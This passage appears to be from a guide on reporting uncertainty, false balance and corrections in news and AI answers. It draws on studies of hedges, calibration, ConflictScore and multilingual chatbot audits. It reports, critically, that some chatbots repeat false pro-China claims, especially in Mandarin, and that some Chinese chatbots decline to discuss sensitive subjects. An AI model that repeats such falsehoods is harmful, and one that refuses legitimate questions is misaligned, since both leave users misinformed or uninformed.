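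The sentence may have done more damage because it doesn't indicate how large the error could be. But when van der Bles and colleagues replaced "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot", or halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. Readers seem to notice the presence of a warning much more than the amount of uncertainty it describes, at least when they have nothing to compare that amount with.

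Some hedges had no detectable effect. Adding "an estimated" or "around" to a figure, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not detectably change how uncertain readers thought it was. Journalists often use these words, and probably believe that they warn readers.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, because Britons disagree strongly about immigration. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but the different wordings affected them much as they affected everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who writes about contested subjects.

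The researchers then tested the wording on the BBC News website, which on 15 October 2019 randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article about unemployment. In the first, the rate had risen to 3.9%. In the second, it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the bare number. "Estimated" again made no clear difference. None of the versions affected trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. However, these readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, and the range was narrow.

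*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about "some uncertainty" lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the people who produced the figure. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range to the number of daily deaths didn't make readers think the figure was more uncertain, so ranges can go unnoticed too. Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in either study.

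These results support giving a range when one exists. If readers trust a number less as a result, that isn't necessarily bad, because they should have less trust in a poorly supported toll. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about people who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain. A better test of a hedge would be whether readers trust weak claims less and strong claims as much as before, but these experiments didn't measure that.

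Most uncertainty about wars also cannot be calculated as a range. Statisticians can calculate one for unemployment from the size of their survey, but nobody can do that for a death toll from a single health office, and an invented range would be worse than a vague sentence. A reporter can still give the spread of the available counts, such as "between 19, according to burial records, and 31, according to the health office". Van der Bles and colleagues left doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence to future research. "Could not independently verify" expresses doubts of this kind, so their experiments provide little evidence of how readers understand that phrase.

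### Calibration and the Brier score

Readers can learn to rely on someone's "80%" only if about 80% of the claims that person labels that way turn out to be true. This match between stated confidence and results is called calibration. If an assistant gives ten claims an 80% chance of being true and six prove true, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score puts a number on such errors:

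Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If an assistant gives ten claims an 80% probability each and six prove true, each true claim contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.8, so the average is 0.28. The assistant would have scored 0.24 if it had said 60% each time. It also did worse than an assistant that expressed no view by saying 50% about everything, which always scores 0.25.

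A perfectly calibrated assistant may still not help its user tell true claims from false ones. If six of ten claims are true, for example, an assistant that gives each one a 60% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that it gives 80% to five claims, four of which are true, and 40% to the other five, two of which are true. It is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 because it has partly separated the true claims from the false ones.

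Ten claims are also far too few to judge anyone's calibration. A perfectly calibrated speaker who assigns 80% to each of ten claims will, by chance, get six or fewer right about one time in eight. Testers need hundreds of claims with known answers. Disputed events often don't provide enough of these, because some questions, such as who fired the munition that hit al-Ahli, may never have an answer that everyone accepts.

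### How well models express their confidence

A language model's confidence can mean the probabilities it computes while producing an answer, the confidence it states in the answer, or the confidence that a user perceives. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that these don't match. They tested 23 versions of openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, and measured confidence in four ways:

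- **Internal probability:** how much probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer.
- **Consistency:** how often it gave the same answer when asked ten times.
- **Words:** the hedge it used when asked for a suitably cautious answer.
- **Percentage:** the number it gave when asked how confident it was.

To turn hedges into numbers, they asked native speakers of each language how confident an AI model seemed when it used various phrases.

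Of the four measures of confidence, internal probability was the best calibrated, followed by consistency, words and, last, percentages. Models tended to give round figures such as 75%, and sometimes gave confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. A user who asks an assistant "How sure are you, as a percentage?" may therefore get the least reliable of the four measures.

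Asking for a hedged answer also seemed to widen the gap between internal probability and accuracy. The gap averaged 11 percentage points when models simply chose an answer, but 28 when the prompt gave examples of hedged answers and asked for one. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, as in an ordinary conversation, internal probability no longer matched accuracy better than hedges did. Its gap grew to about 54 points, compared with 49 for hedges. Without options, internal probability partly reflects how natural the wording is, rather than whether the answer is right.

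People don't agree about what the models' hedges mean, either. The ranges the native speakers gave for each phrase averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most cautious phrases than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. A literal translation of "probably" can therefore convey a different level of confidence. Terranova and colleagues also cite research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) suggesting that users may overestimate a model's confidence even when it hedges.

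The tested models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so they were much smaller than the leading assistants. Calibration improved with size, so the leading assistants may well do better. The test questions also had settled answers, which disputed events do not. An assistant can be almost certain that it has summarised its sources correctly and still be wrong about the event, because all of them may have copied one wrong report. For news, an assistant should base its hedges mainly on what it can show the user, such as who made the claim, how many independent sources support it and what anyone has checked.

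### When summaries lose the doubt

An assistant can drop the uncertainty in its sources, just as it can drop the speaker in the attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues described. The reader experiments suggest that even a small cut can matter. One of the test articles said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000. A summary that shortened this to "fell by an estimated 116,000" would leave out that the drop might have been as small as 17,000, and van der Bles and colleagues found that readers don't take "estimated" as a warning.

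A general disclaimer in the summary wouldn't fix this. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence, so it gives the user no reason to doubt the unemployment figure more than the name of the country. If space is short, an assistant should drop a minor detail before it drops the range.

### Putting the doubt in the right place

An accurate caveat can come too late. In an answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI credited a fake video's story to *Le Point*, then described "what's been reported" and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph. There, under the heading "Context & caveats", it said it couldn't find official confirmation "yet". It repeated the warning at the end.

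NPR didn't count this as a successful rebuttal. University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they excuse a company "if you have to scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach them. Someone who reads only the first paragraph would believe the story and think a respected magazine had reported it.

The caveat's wording was also a problem, because "yet" suggests that confirmation may be on its way. Meta AI also expressed doubt about the wrong thing, since the missing government statement mattered less than whether *Le Point* had published the report. If it had looked for the article and not found it, it could have opened with "I can't find this report on *Le Point*'s website, and I found no official confirmation." That answer would have been accurate even if Meta AI didn't know the video was fake.

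Any doubt that would change whether the user believes the main claim should come before the claim or in the same sentence. Smaller doubts can come later. If the health office's toll might be off by one or two, a note further down is enough, and putting it first would make a sound figure look suspect.

Making assistants hedge everything in response to cases like this would also mislead users. Suppose someone asks what happened in Telmar and gets this answer: "There are reports that some kind of incident may have occurred in Telmar. Details remain unclear and accounts differ, so it is important to consult multiple sources." The agency's reporter filmed the wrecked market, so there is no doubt that an explosion happened. The answer treats this verified fact like an unverified accusation. It also tells the user almost nothing, since hardly any discovery about Telmar could prove it wrong.

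The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises understated confidence. If 95% of a set of claims are true, a system that gives each claim a 95% probability scores about 0.05, while one that gives each 50% scores 0.25. ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Kent warned that readers who see too many trivial uses of "possible" may miss the one that should prompt them to prepare.

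Piling up hedges in a sentence is no better. Kent pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it likely" would mean about 56%, which almost no writer intends. One hedge for each doubtful claim is normally enough, and a verified claim doesn't need any. An assistant could tell its user about Telmar on Tuesday evening: "An explosion wrecked the market this morning, and a news agency filmed the damage. The health office says 31 people died, but I found no independent count. Witnesses blame the air force, which says none of its aircraft flew today, and I found no evidence that settles it."

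## Reporting conflicting accounts without false balance

On Tuesday evening, an assistant can fairly tell its user that witnesses blame the air force for the explosion in Telmar and that the air force denies it. Three weeks later, when bomb fragments, flight records and dated video all point to the air force, the same sentence is misleading, although both halves are still true. This is false balance, which means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Reporters also make the opposite mistake of choosing a side before they have the evidence.

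### What would settle the dispute

People call many things "disputed" that have little in common. It helps to ask what would settle the argument:

| Question | Example from Telmar | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Was it a bomb or a gas explosion? | The crater, fragments and footage |
| Who did it? | Was it the air force or the rebels? | Flight records, weapon parts or an admission |
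| How many died? | Was it 19 or 31? | Named lists, burial records or surveys |
| Which word applies? | Was it a war crime? | An agreed definition and the facts it requires |
| What ought to be done? | Should other countries stop selling the government arms? | Evidence helps, but people also weigh values differently |

The first three questions have true answers, even if nobody ever finds them, so a writer should weigh the accounts by their evidence. The fourth is mixed. "War crime" has a legal definition, but whether it applies to Telmar depends partly on what the air force knew about the people in the market, which a video of the explosion can't show. "Terrorist" is harder to apply because the parties rarely share a definition, and a writer can usually describe the act instead. On the last question, a writer can fairly set out the main positions but should still check the facts each side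 relies on.

Writers can mislead readers by making doubt about one question seem to apply to another. "Whether the air force committed a war crime in Telmar is disputed" may be accurate, but it can leave readers thinking that nobody knows who dropped the bomb.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a procedure for judging whether AI answers are neutral, also sets different standards for different questions. A "should" question calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. If a question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If a user asks for the best case for one side, the neutral response is to write it, not refuse. An assistant can therefore draft the air force's defence on request without creating false balance, because the user knows it is one side's case.

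### Due impartiality

British broadcasters owe their audiences "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality that suits the subject and the state of the evidence. The UK government's *BBC Charter Review* (2025) says that "due impartiality does not mean giving equal weight to all voices". The government is also consulting on whether to make accuracy as important as impartiality in the BBC's mission.

The BBC learned the difference between balance and impartiality largely from its coverage of climate change. In 2011, the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science reporting for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. He thought the reporting was generally good but warned that an "over-rigid" idea of impartiality risked giving "undue attention to marginal opinion", as the LSE recounts. Giving each side a turn is much quicker than finding out who is right, and the Independent quotes Jones as saying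 that a journalist who is unsure of the facts "may apply balance while describing it as impartiality".

Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, became the standard example of false balance. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the BBC accepted that it should have made clear that he held a minority view when he debated a climate scientist on its *Today* programme in 2014. In August 2017, he made false claims on the same programme, and Ofcom later ruled that the interviewer had not challenged him enough.

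The BBC then sent its journalists a four-page "crib sheet", which Hickman (2018) obtained and published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. It told them that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate", just as they would not need someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0 last Saturday, because "the referee has spoken". Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. The crib sheet also separated the claim that climate change makes floods more frequent from the claim that it caused a particular flood, which is much harder to prove. The BBC therefore handled disputes about climate differently depending on what could settle them.

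The football comparison is less useful in a war, because there is often no referee whom both sides accept. Even when someone does investigate, as a police team did with MH17, the side found responsible can reject the investigators.

### How common false balance is

Much of the evidence about false balance comes from climate coverage. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half of a sample of articles from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming. Researchers still cite the study as evidence of how journalists behave now, although the articles it sampled date from 1988 to 2002.

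*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2019 with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries. Two people independently read each of 4,856 articles, and 2,662 took some view of the causes of climate change. Ninety per cent represented the science accurately, 6% balanced it falsely, and 4% denied or played down the human role. Some conservative newspapers, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, did significantly worse. The sample included letters and editorials, which don't follow the norms of news reporting. False balance on this question had become fairly rare in these newspapers, but scientists had been reporting their agreement for decades by then. A war reporter may have had the decisive evidence for only a day.

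Language models also seem to handle climate change well. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat towards false balance when a user sounded sceptical of the science, and none did. Llama's use of phrases asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled, while Mistral hardly reacted. This may not extend to a strike that happened last week, because the climate consensus probably appeared thousands of times in the models' training data and accounts of the strike can't have.

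Accusations of bias can make false balance more likely. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes how such accusations, whether fair or not, can push reporters to "over-correct" by adding the other side's talking points even when these have no factual basis. AI companies face accusations of bias too, and pleasing users won't necessarily lead them to the right balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people disliked AI answers on political subjects for reasons that included both one-sidedness and "both sides ism".

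### A denial against overwhelming evidence

The best argument for giving both accounts is that writers are sometimes wrong about which one the evidence supports, and readers who have seen only one account can't notice the mistake. The Associated Press editor sincerely couldn't imagine a US intelligence official being wrong about the missile in Poland, but the official was wrong. The argument is stronger for an assistant, because a popular model may repeat the same mistake in answers to millions of people, with no competing account beside it.

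The best argument for stating the better-supported account in one's own voice is that readers judge accounts partly by how the writer treats them. Few readers can examine flight records themselves. If each side gets one sentence, they will reasonably conclude that the writer found the two about equally convincing. A rule of equal treatment would also let any guilty party create doubt just by issuing a denial. Repeating a false claim can itself make it more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports experiments in which about nine in ten participants accepted that humans are changing the climate, yet a single repetition still made sceptical claims seem truer to them.

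Suppose that, three weeks on, the fragments, records and video from Telmar have put the odds that the air force did it at 100 to 1. On the figures used earlier, the air force's denial lowers those odds only to 96 to 1, so the probability that it was responsible stays at about 99%. A reader who took equal space for the two accounts to mean equal evidence would put it at 50%.

That rules out equal weight, but it doesn't justify omitting the denial. The air force is entitled to have its answer reported, and someone who has heard the denial on state television needs to know why they shouldn't believe it. A reporter can also check part of the denial. A good account would be: "An air force plane bombed the market, as bomb fragments, flight records and dated video show. The air force says none of its aircraft flew that day, but the records show two over the town."

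The first argument therefore supports mentioning the weaker account, and the second supports giving it less weight, and a writer can usually do both. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, call this approach "weight of evidence". In a broadcast debate, it can mean inviting more people who represent the scientific consensus than deny it, or warning the audience about false balance beforehand. In a short written answer, the writer applies it mostly by choosing what to state as fact, what to put first and how much space to give each account.

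Writers still have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. After the al-Ahli explosion, the evidence supported saying that a rocket was probably the cause, but it did not identify who had fired it, so a writer who named a culprit would have gone too far. Showing the evidence beside the conclusion at least lets readers object if the writer has misjudged it.

### Death tolls in Gaza

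Both sides of the war in Gaza have argued about the number of dead since October 2023, and most figures in the news come from one source, the territory's health ministry. News organisations often call it "the Hamas-run health ministry". Hamas has governed Gaza since 2007, so the label is accurate, and readers can see from it that the source has an interest. The label also raises the suspicion that the number is propaganda, which readers can't judge without knowing how the ministry counts.

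The count is based mainly on bodies recorded in hospitals and morgues. Staff there record each person's name, age, sex and identity number and send the records to a central register. After fighting disabled much of the hospital system in late 2023, the ministry also drew on media reports, which are weaker evidence, and later let families report deaths through an online form. The count doesn't separate fighters from civilians, and it misses many people whose bodies are still under rubble.

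In late October 2023, President Joe Biden said he had no confidence in the death toll the Palestinians were using. The next day, Gaza's health ministry published a list of 6,747 names of the dead, most with identity numbers. A list like this is much easier to test than a total, because a researcher can look for duplicates, impossible ages and people who are still alive.

The ministry's record in earlier wars was good. For the 2014 war, it counted 2,310 dead, the United Nations 2,251 and Israel 2,125. Its early figures for single events have been less reliable. It put the dead at al-Ahli at 471, while American intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300. A reader who knew both facts would trust the ministry's running total more than its first figure for last night's explosion, a distinction that readers can't draw from the words "Hamas-run".

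Later studies suggest that the total was too low. A team led by Zeina Jamaluddine of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published an estimate in *The Lancet* in January 2025. The researchers compared three lists of the dead: the ministry's hospital records, its online form and obituaries on social media. The method, called capture–recapture, is easiest to see with two lists:

Estimated total = names on list A × names on list B ÷ names on both

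If a hospital list has 600 names, an obituary list has 300, and 200 people are on both, the hospitals recorded two-thirds of the people in the obituaries. If they also recorded two-thirds of everyone who died, 900 people died. This estimate is too low if being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other.

Jamaluddine's team estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with a range from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, about 41% fewer. Two of the three lists the study used came from the ministry, so it isn't fully independent. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat used separate data. Interviewers asked 2,000 households in Gaza what had happened to their members, and the results implied about 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a range from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for the same period was more than a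 third lower. Surveys like this tend to miss families in which nobody survived.

In January 2026, Israeli newspapers citing military officials reported that the army now accepted a death toll of about 70,000 as broadly accurate. An army spokesperson said the reports did not reflect official data. If the reports are right, the main remaining dispute is over how many of the dead were fighters. Writing "Israel disputes the toll" would confuse that with a dispute over how many people died.

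The studies don't support everything officials in Gaza have said. The government's media office claimed for months that about 70% of the dead were women and children. Jamaluddine's team put the share at 59%, even with elderly people included.

Labels can also bias a report when writers apply them to only one side's sources. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists a similar technique, giving one party's sources respectable titles and the other's dismissive ones. An assistant that writes "Hamas-run" before every Palestinian figure but gives Israeli military figures no description tells its user about only one side's interest. It could write instead: "Gaza's health ministry, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, had recorded 37,877 deaths by the end of June 2024. It doesn't separate fighters from civilians. A later study in *The Lancet* estimated about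 64,000 deaths from injuries."

### Scoring answers for conflict

Researchers who test AI answers often check whether some document supports each claim. An answer can pass that test and still hide a dispute, because another document may contradict the same claim. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, published a measure in June 2026 that is meant to catch this. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The labels produce two scores, and lower is better for both:

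CS-C = claims that some documents support and others contradict ÷ all claims

CS-R = average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

In the researchers' example, four of an answer's six claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R accounts for how lopsided each conflict is. A claim that nine documents support and one contradicts contributes 0.1, while an even split contributes 0.5. The average in the example is 0.38.

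In 93% of 2,293 test cases, the labelling correctly showed whether a claim was in conflict. The researchers checked 50 of the errors and found that 28 came from mistakes in the test data.

Liu and colleagues then asked three models to write short reports from web pages that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention conflict. A "balanced" prompt told the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a "super-balanced" one added detailed rules about hedging and attribution. The average CS-C over 100 reports hardly moved:

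| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

This could mean that models don't follow instructions to be balanced, but the measure may also be flawed. The detailed rules encourage sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y". If the program splits that sentence in two and drops the attribution, each half conflicts with the other side's documents. The researchers suspect this happened, which would mean some models lost points for following the prompt.

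ConflictScore could also reward false balance. Suppose an assistant has six documents about Telmar, five from investigators who blame the air force and one containing the air force's denial. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. If the program keeps each answer whole, the scores are:

| Answer | Supporting | Contradicting | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
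| "The air force bombed the market." | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| "The air force did not bomb the market." | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| "Some say the air force bombed the market and others say it did not." | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The air force bombed the market, although it denies this." | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The falsely balanced third answer and the much better fourth one both get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't adjust for copies. If ten websites reprinted the denial, the true first answer would have a CS-R of 0.69, and the false second one would have 0.31.

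Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats all documents equally, whatever their quality. That matters less for questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, where reasonable people disagree and a report should mention both views. A developer who trained a news assistant to lower its ConflictScore would need to check separately whether its answers reflect the strength of the evidence.

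The measure is more useful for prompting a model to recheck its answers. In another experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, were told which of their claims conflicted, and then answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to attend to the evidence. On the questions with conflicts, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

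The warning also introduced errors, though. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the warning, the model noticed that its sources conflicted, but it settled the conflict by counting pages. It changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages called chewing gum illegal.

### Telling a model to leave a dispute open

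Prompts had a much larger effect in Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, which looked at how different language editions describe contested events in Romanian history. One was the night in 1462 when Vlad the Impaler, ruler of Wallachia, attacked the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The researchers took conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles, for example that the attack was a victory or a failed assassination, and asked a model to summarise them. A second AI system graded the results from 0 to 1:

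| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say who claims what, and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often settled the dispute by choosing one side's version, including on whether the attack had succeeded. A reader would not have known that the articles disagreed.

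The perfect score for the last instruction is less impressive because the instruction nearly repeats the marking scheme. Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that represents the conflict accurately and attributes each claim without endorsing it. The comparison also covers only one event. It is still good evidence that asking for a summary can make a model hide a disagreement, and that a modest change to the instruction can prevent this.

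A news assistant should say who bombed Telmar once the evidence has settled it, so "Do not resolve it" would be a bad standing order. Creanga and colleagues warn of false balance when one account is "demonstrably pseudohistorical". They also distinguish disagreements about interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from contradictions about facts. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, a model should report both numbers and say whether anything supports one over the other. Reporting the average, 8,250, would invent a figure that neither side believes.

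### The same question in another language

The Wikipedia study also shows how much the available sources can depend on language. Creanga and colleagues found 119 citations across the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian version of events, while the Hungarian article cited both sides about equally. If a model learned about the battle mainly from one edition, its sources would appear to agree.

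Models give different answers in different languages, even when they admit that a question is open. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6% of about 76,000 answers named just one person, but which rivals the others included depended on the language. The models named Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and only about half of answers in other languages. The share of answers naming the Chinese printer Bi Sheng was 19 percentage points higher in Chinese. Famous claimants such as Bell and Marconi appeared in nearly every answer in every language. People who ask in English are therefore less likely to learn that Popov has a claim than people who ask in Russian.

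The language of a question also affects what a model produces as a neutral answer. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%, so switching assistants would do little to remove the difference. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

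However, only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% came mostly from how the researchers worded the request. A user who gets different answers from an assistant to the same question in Russian and English may just be seeing the effect of slightly different wording. Amayuelas and colleagues also used a single translation of their prompts, so they can't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording.

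When a claim is simply false, whether a user gets the truth can depend on the language they ask in. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes an audit that NewsGuard published in July 2026. NewsGuard put ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots, asking about each claim once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English answers.

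One false claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Asked about it in English, Mistral's assistant said there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of such a petition. Asked in Mandarin, it answered yes, "according to multiple media reports", and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets. The French government says employees of Chinese state media run the network.

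Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language, and the citations fit that explanation. Chatbots cited the Chinese-language site of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin but never cited Sputnik in English. NewsGuard reached a similar conclusion after an earlier audit in seven languages. But the subject mattered at least as much as the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West, perhaps because fewer international outlets cover Taiwanese politics.

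The figures for individual chatbots are much weaker evidence, since each gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI had the widest gap, with 10% in English (two answers) and 25% in Mandarin (five). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English. The audit also used only claims that favour China, so it can't show whether Mandarin answers are less accurate in general.

Refusing to answer isn't a solution, because a user who asks about the petition and gets no answer still doesn't know that it is false. Lin and Blachez's follow-up audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

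An assistant that can search in several languages could look for sources in more than the one its user writes in. If Mistral's assistant had searched for the petition in English as well as Mandarin, it might have learned that the story came from Chinese state media and that nobody else had found evidence for it. It should then tell the user that in the language they asked in.

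## Breaking news, updates and corrections

An answer that weighs every account of an event fairly can still be out of date the next morning. In Telmar, the health office announced 31 deaths on Tuesday and lowered the figure to 27 on Wednesday, and burial records later showed 19. Newsrooms label such changes so that readers can tell whether the facts changed or the newsroom made a mistake. An AI assistant has to understand those labels when it reads news pages, and its own mistakes should be corrected too.

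### Updates, corrections and editors' notes

The simplest label is the timestamp at the top of the page. In a version of its policies archived in 2020, The Washington Post considered it unnecessary to mark every update, because the timestamp shows readers that a story is still developing. But a timestamp applies to the whole page, not to individual sentences. If the agency adds a witness's name to its Telmar report on Thursday, the page will carry Thursday's date above Tuesday's death toll, and an assistant that dates the toll by the page will be off by two days.

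Newsrooms often add a list of what they know and don't know. At 6 pm on Tuesday, the agency's list might read:

- We know that an explosion wrecked the market, because our reporter filmed the damage.
- We have not confirmed the health office's toll of 31, or the witnesses' claim that an air force plane bombed the market.
- We don't know how many people are missing.

Editors can revise one line without rewriting the article, and readers who come back on Wednesday can see which questions the agency has answered. An assistant can also repeat such a list safely, as long as it repeats the time too.

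Other changes need a more explicit label. The *Post*'s policy and the Reuters handbook, which Reuters Fact Check's *Criteria 6.5* reproduces, together cover most of the labels in use:

| Label | What it tells the reader | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Update | There is new information | The earlier version was right when it appeared |
| Refile (Reuters) | The earlier version had a trivial slip | A typo or dropped word didn't change the meaning |
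| Clarification (*Post*) | The facts were right but the wording was unclear or incomplete | The article needs more detail, or a response that reporters failed to seek |
| Correction | The newsroom published a factual error | The error affects the meaning or the story's credibility |
| Editor's note (*Post*) | The problem may go beyond one fact | There are doubts about the article's whole substance, its ethics or its standards |
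| Withdrawal, or "kill" (Reuters) | Readers shouldn't rely on the story | The story is too flawed for an ordinary correction |

The agency should issue an update if the toll rises because three of the injured die in hospital on Wednesday, and a correction if its reporter misheard "thirteen" as "thirty-one". Reuters has a further label, "official", for errors that a source made and has since acknowledged. It would apply if the health office admitted entering some names twice, and clients would know from it that the office, not the agency, made the mistake.

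Deborah Dwyer, who wrote her doctorate on accuracy in journalism, told Scolman in *Correcting the record* that journalists try to be accurate when they publish, while audiences expect accuracy when they read. An assistant's users also expect accuracy when they read. Someone who asks about Telmar on Thursday wants Thursday's best figure, so correctly copying the toll from a report that was right on Tuesday isn't enough.

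Dwyer wants newsrooms to avoid the word "correction" for updates, since it reduces trust in them. Newsrooms are probably more tempted to do the reverse and call a correction something milder. Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) bans the terms "recasts", "fixes", "clarifies", "minor edits" and "changes" for corrections of factual errors. Reuters forbids its journalists to overwrite a mistake with an update, or to drop a wrong quotation quietly from the next version. A line at the top of a corrected story must state exactly what the correction changes. The next update gets a new story number, so the corrected version stays on clients' screens.

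The *Post* allows a clarification when "new reporting has shifted our account of an event". This is harder to defend because, if the new reporting shows that the old account was false, a reader who sees "clarification" will think the article was merely unclear.

The *New York Times* corrects errors of fact, but it typically uses an editors' note when it failed to call someone for a response or left readers with the wrong impression, its standards editor told CJR's *New York Times public editor* (2020). These notes tend to come late and can take days or even months. The one about the al-Ahli explosion took six days, and by then most readers had moved on to other news.

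A publisher can also add a note but leave the faulty text in place. In October 2019, the *Times* reported that the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi had paid a rival group to hide him, relying on what appeared to be receipts. A researcher who had checked some of them later concluded that all eight were forgeries. The *Times* put a note at the top of the article and linked to a new story about the dispute. Eight months later, the article still said the researcher had found that four receipts "did not appear to have been forged". A person reading from the top would see the note first, but an assistant whose search system passes it only the most relevant paragraph might get that claim without it. Systems that split pages into passages should therefore attach any correction or note to every passage from the page.

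### Withdrawing a story

In April 2011, the Associated Press reported that General Electric would repay a $3.2 billion tax refund to the US Treasury. Thirty-five minutes later, it withdrew the story with an "urgent kill". KUNC's *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes* (2011) quotes the notice, in which the agency named the false claim and attributed even the reason for the withdrawal, explaining that the story relied on a press release "that GE says was a hoax".

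A more recent notice is less informative. Associated Press' *STORY REMOVED* (2025) told readers that the agency had withdrawn a roundup of US editorials because one was outdated, and that a new version would follow. The notice did not say which editorial was outdated or what had changed.

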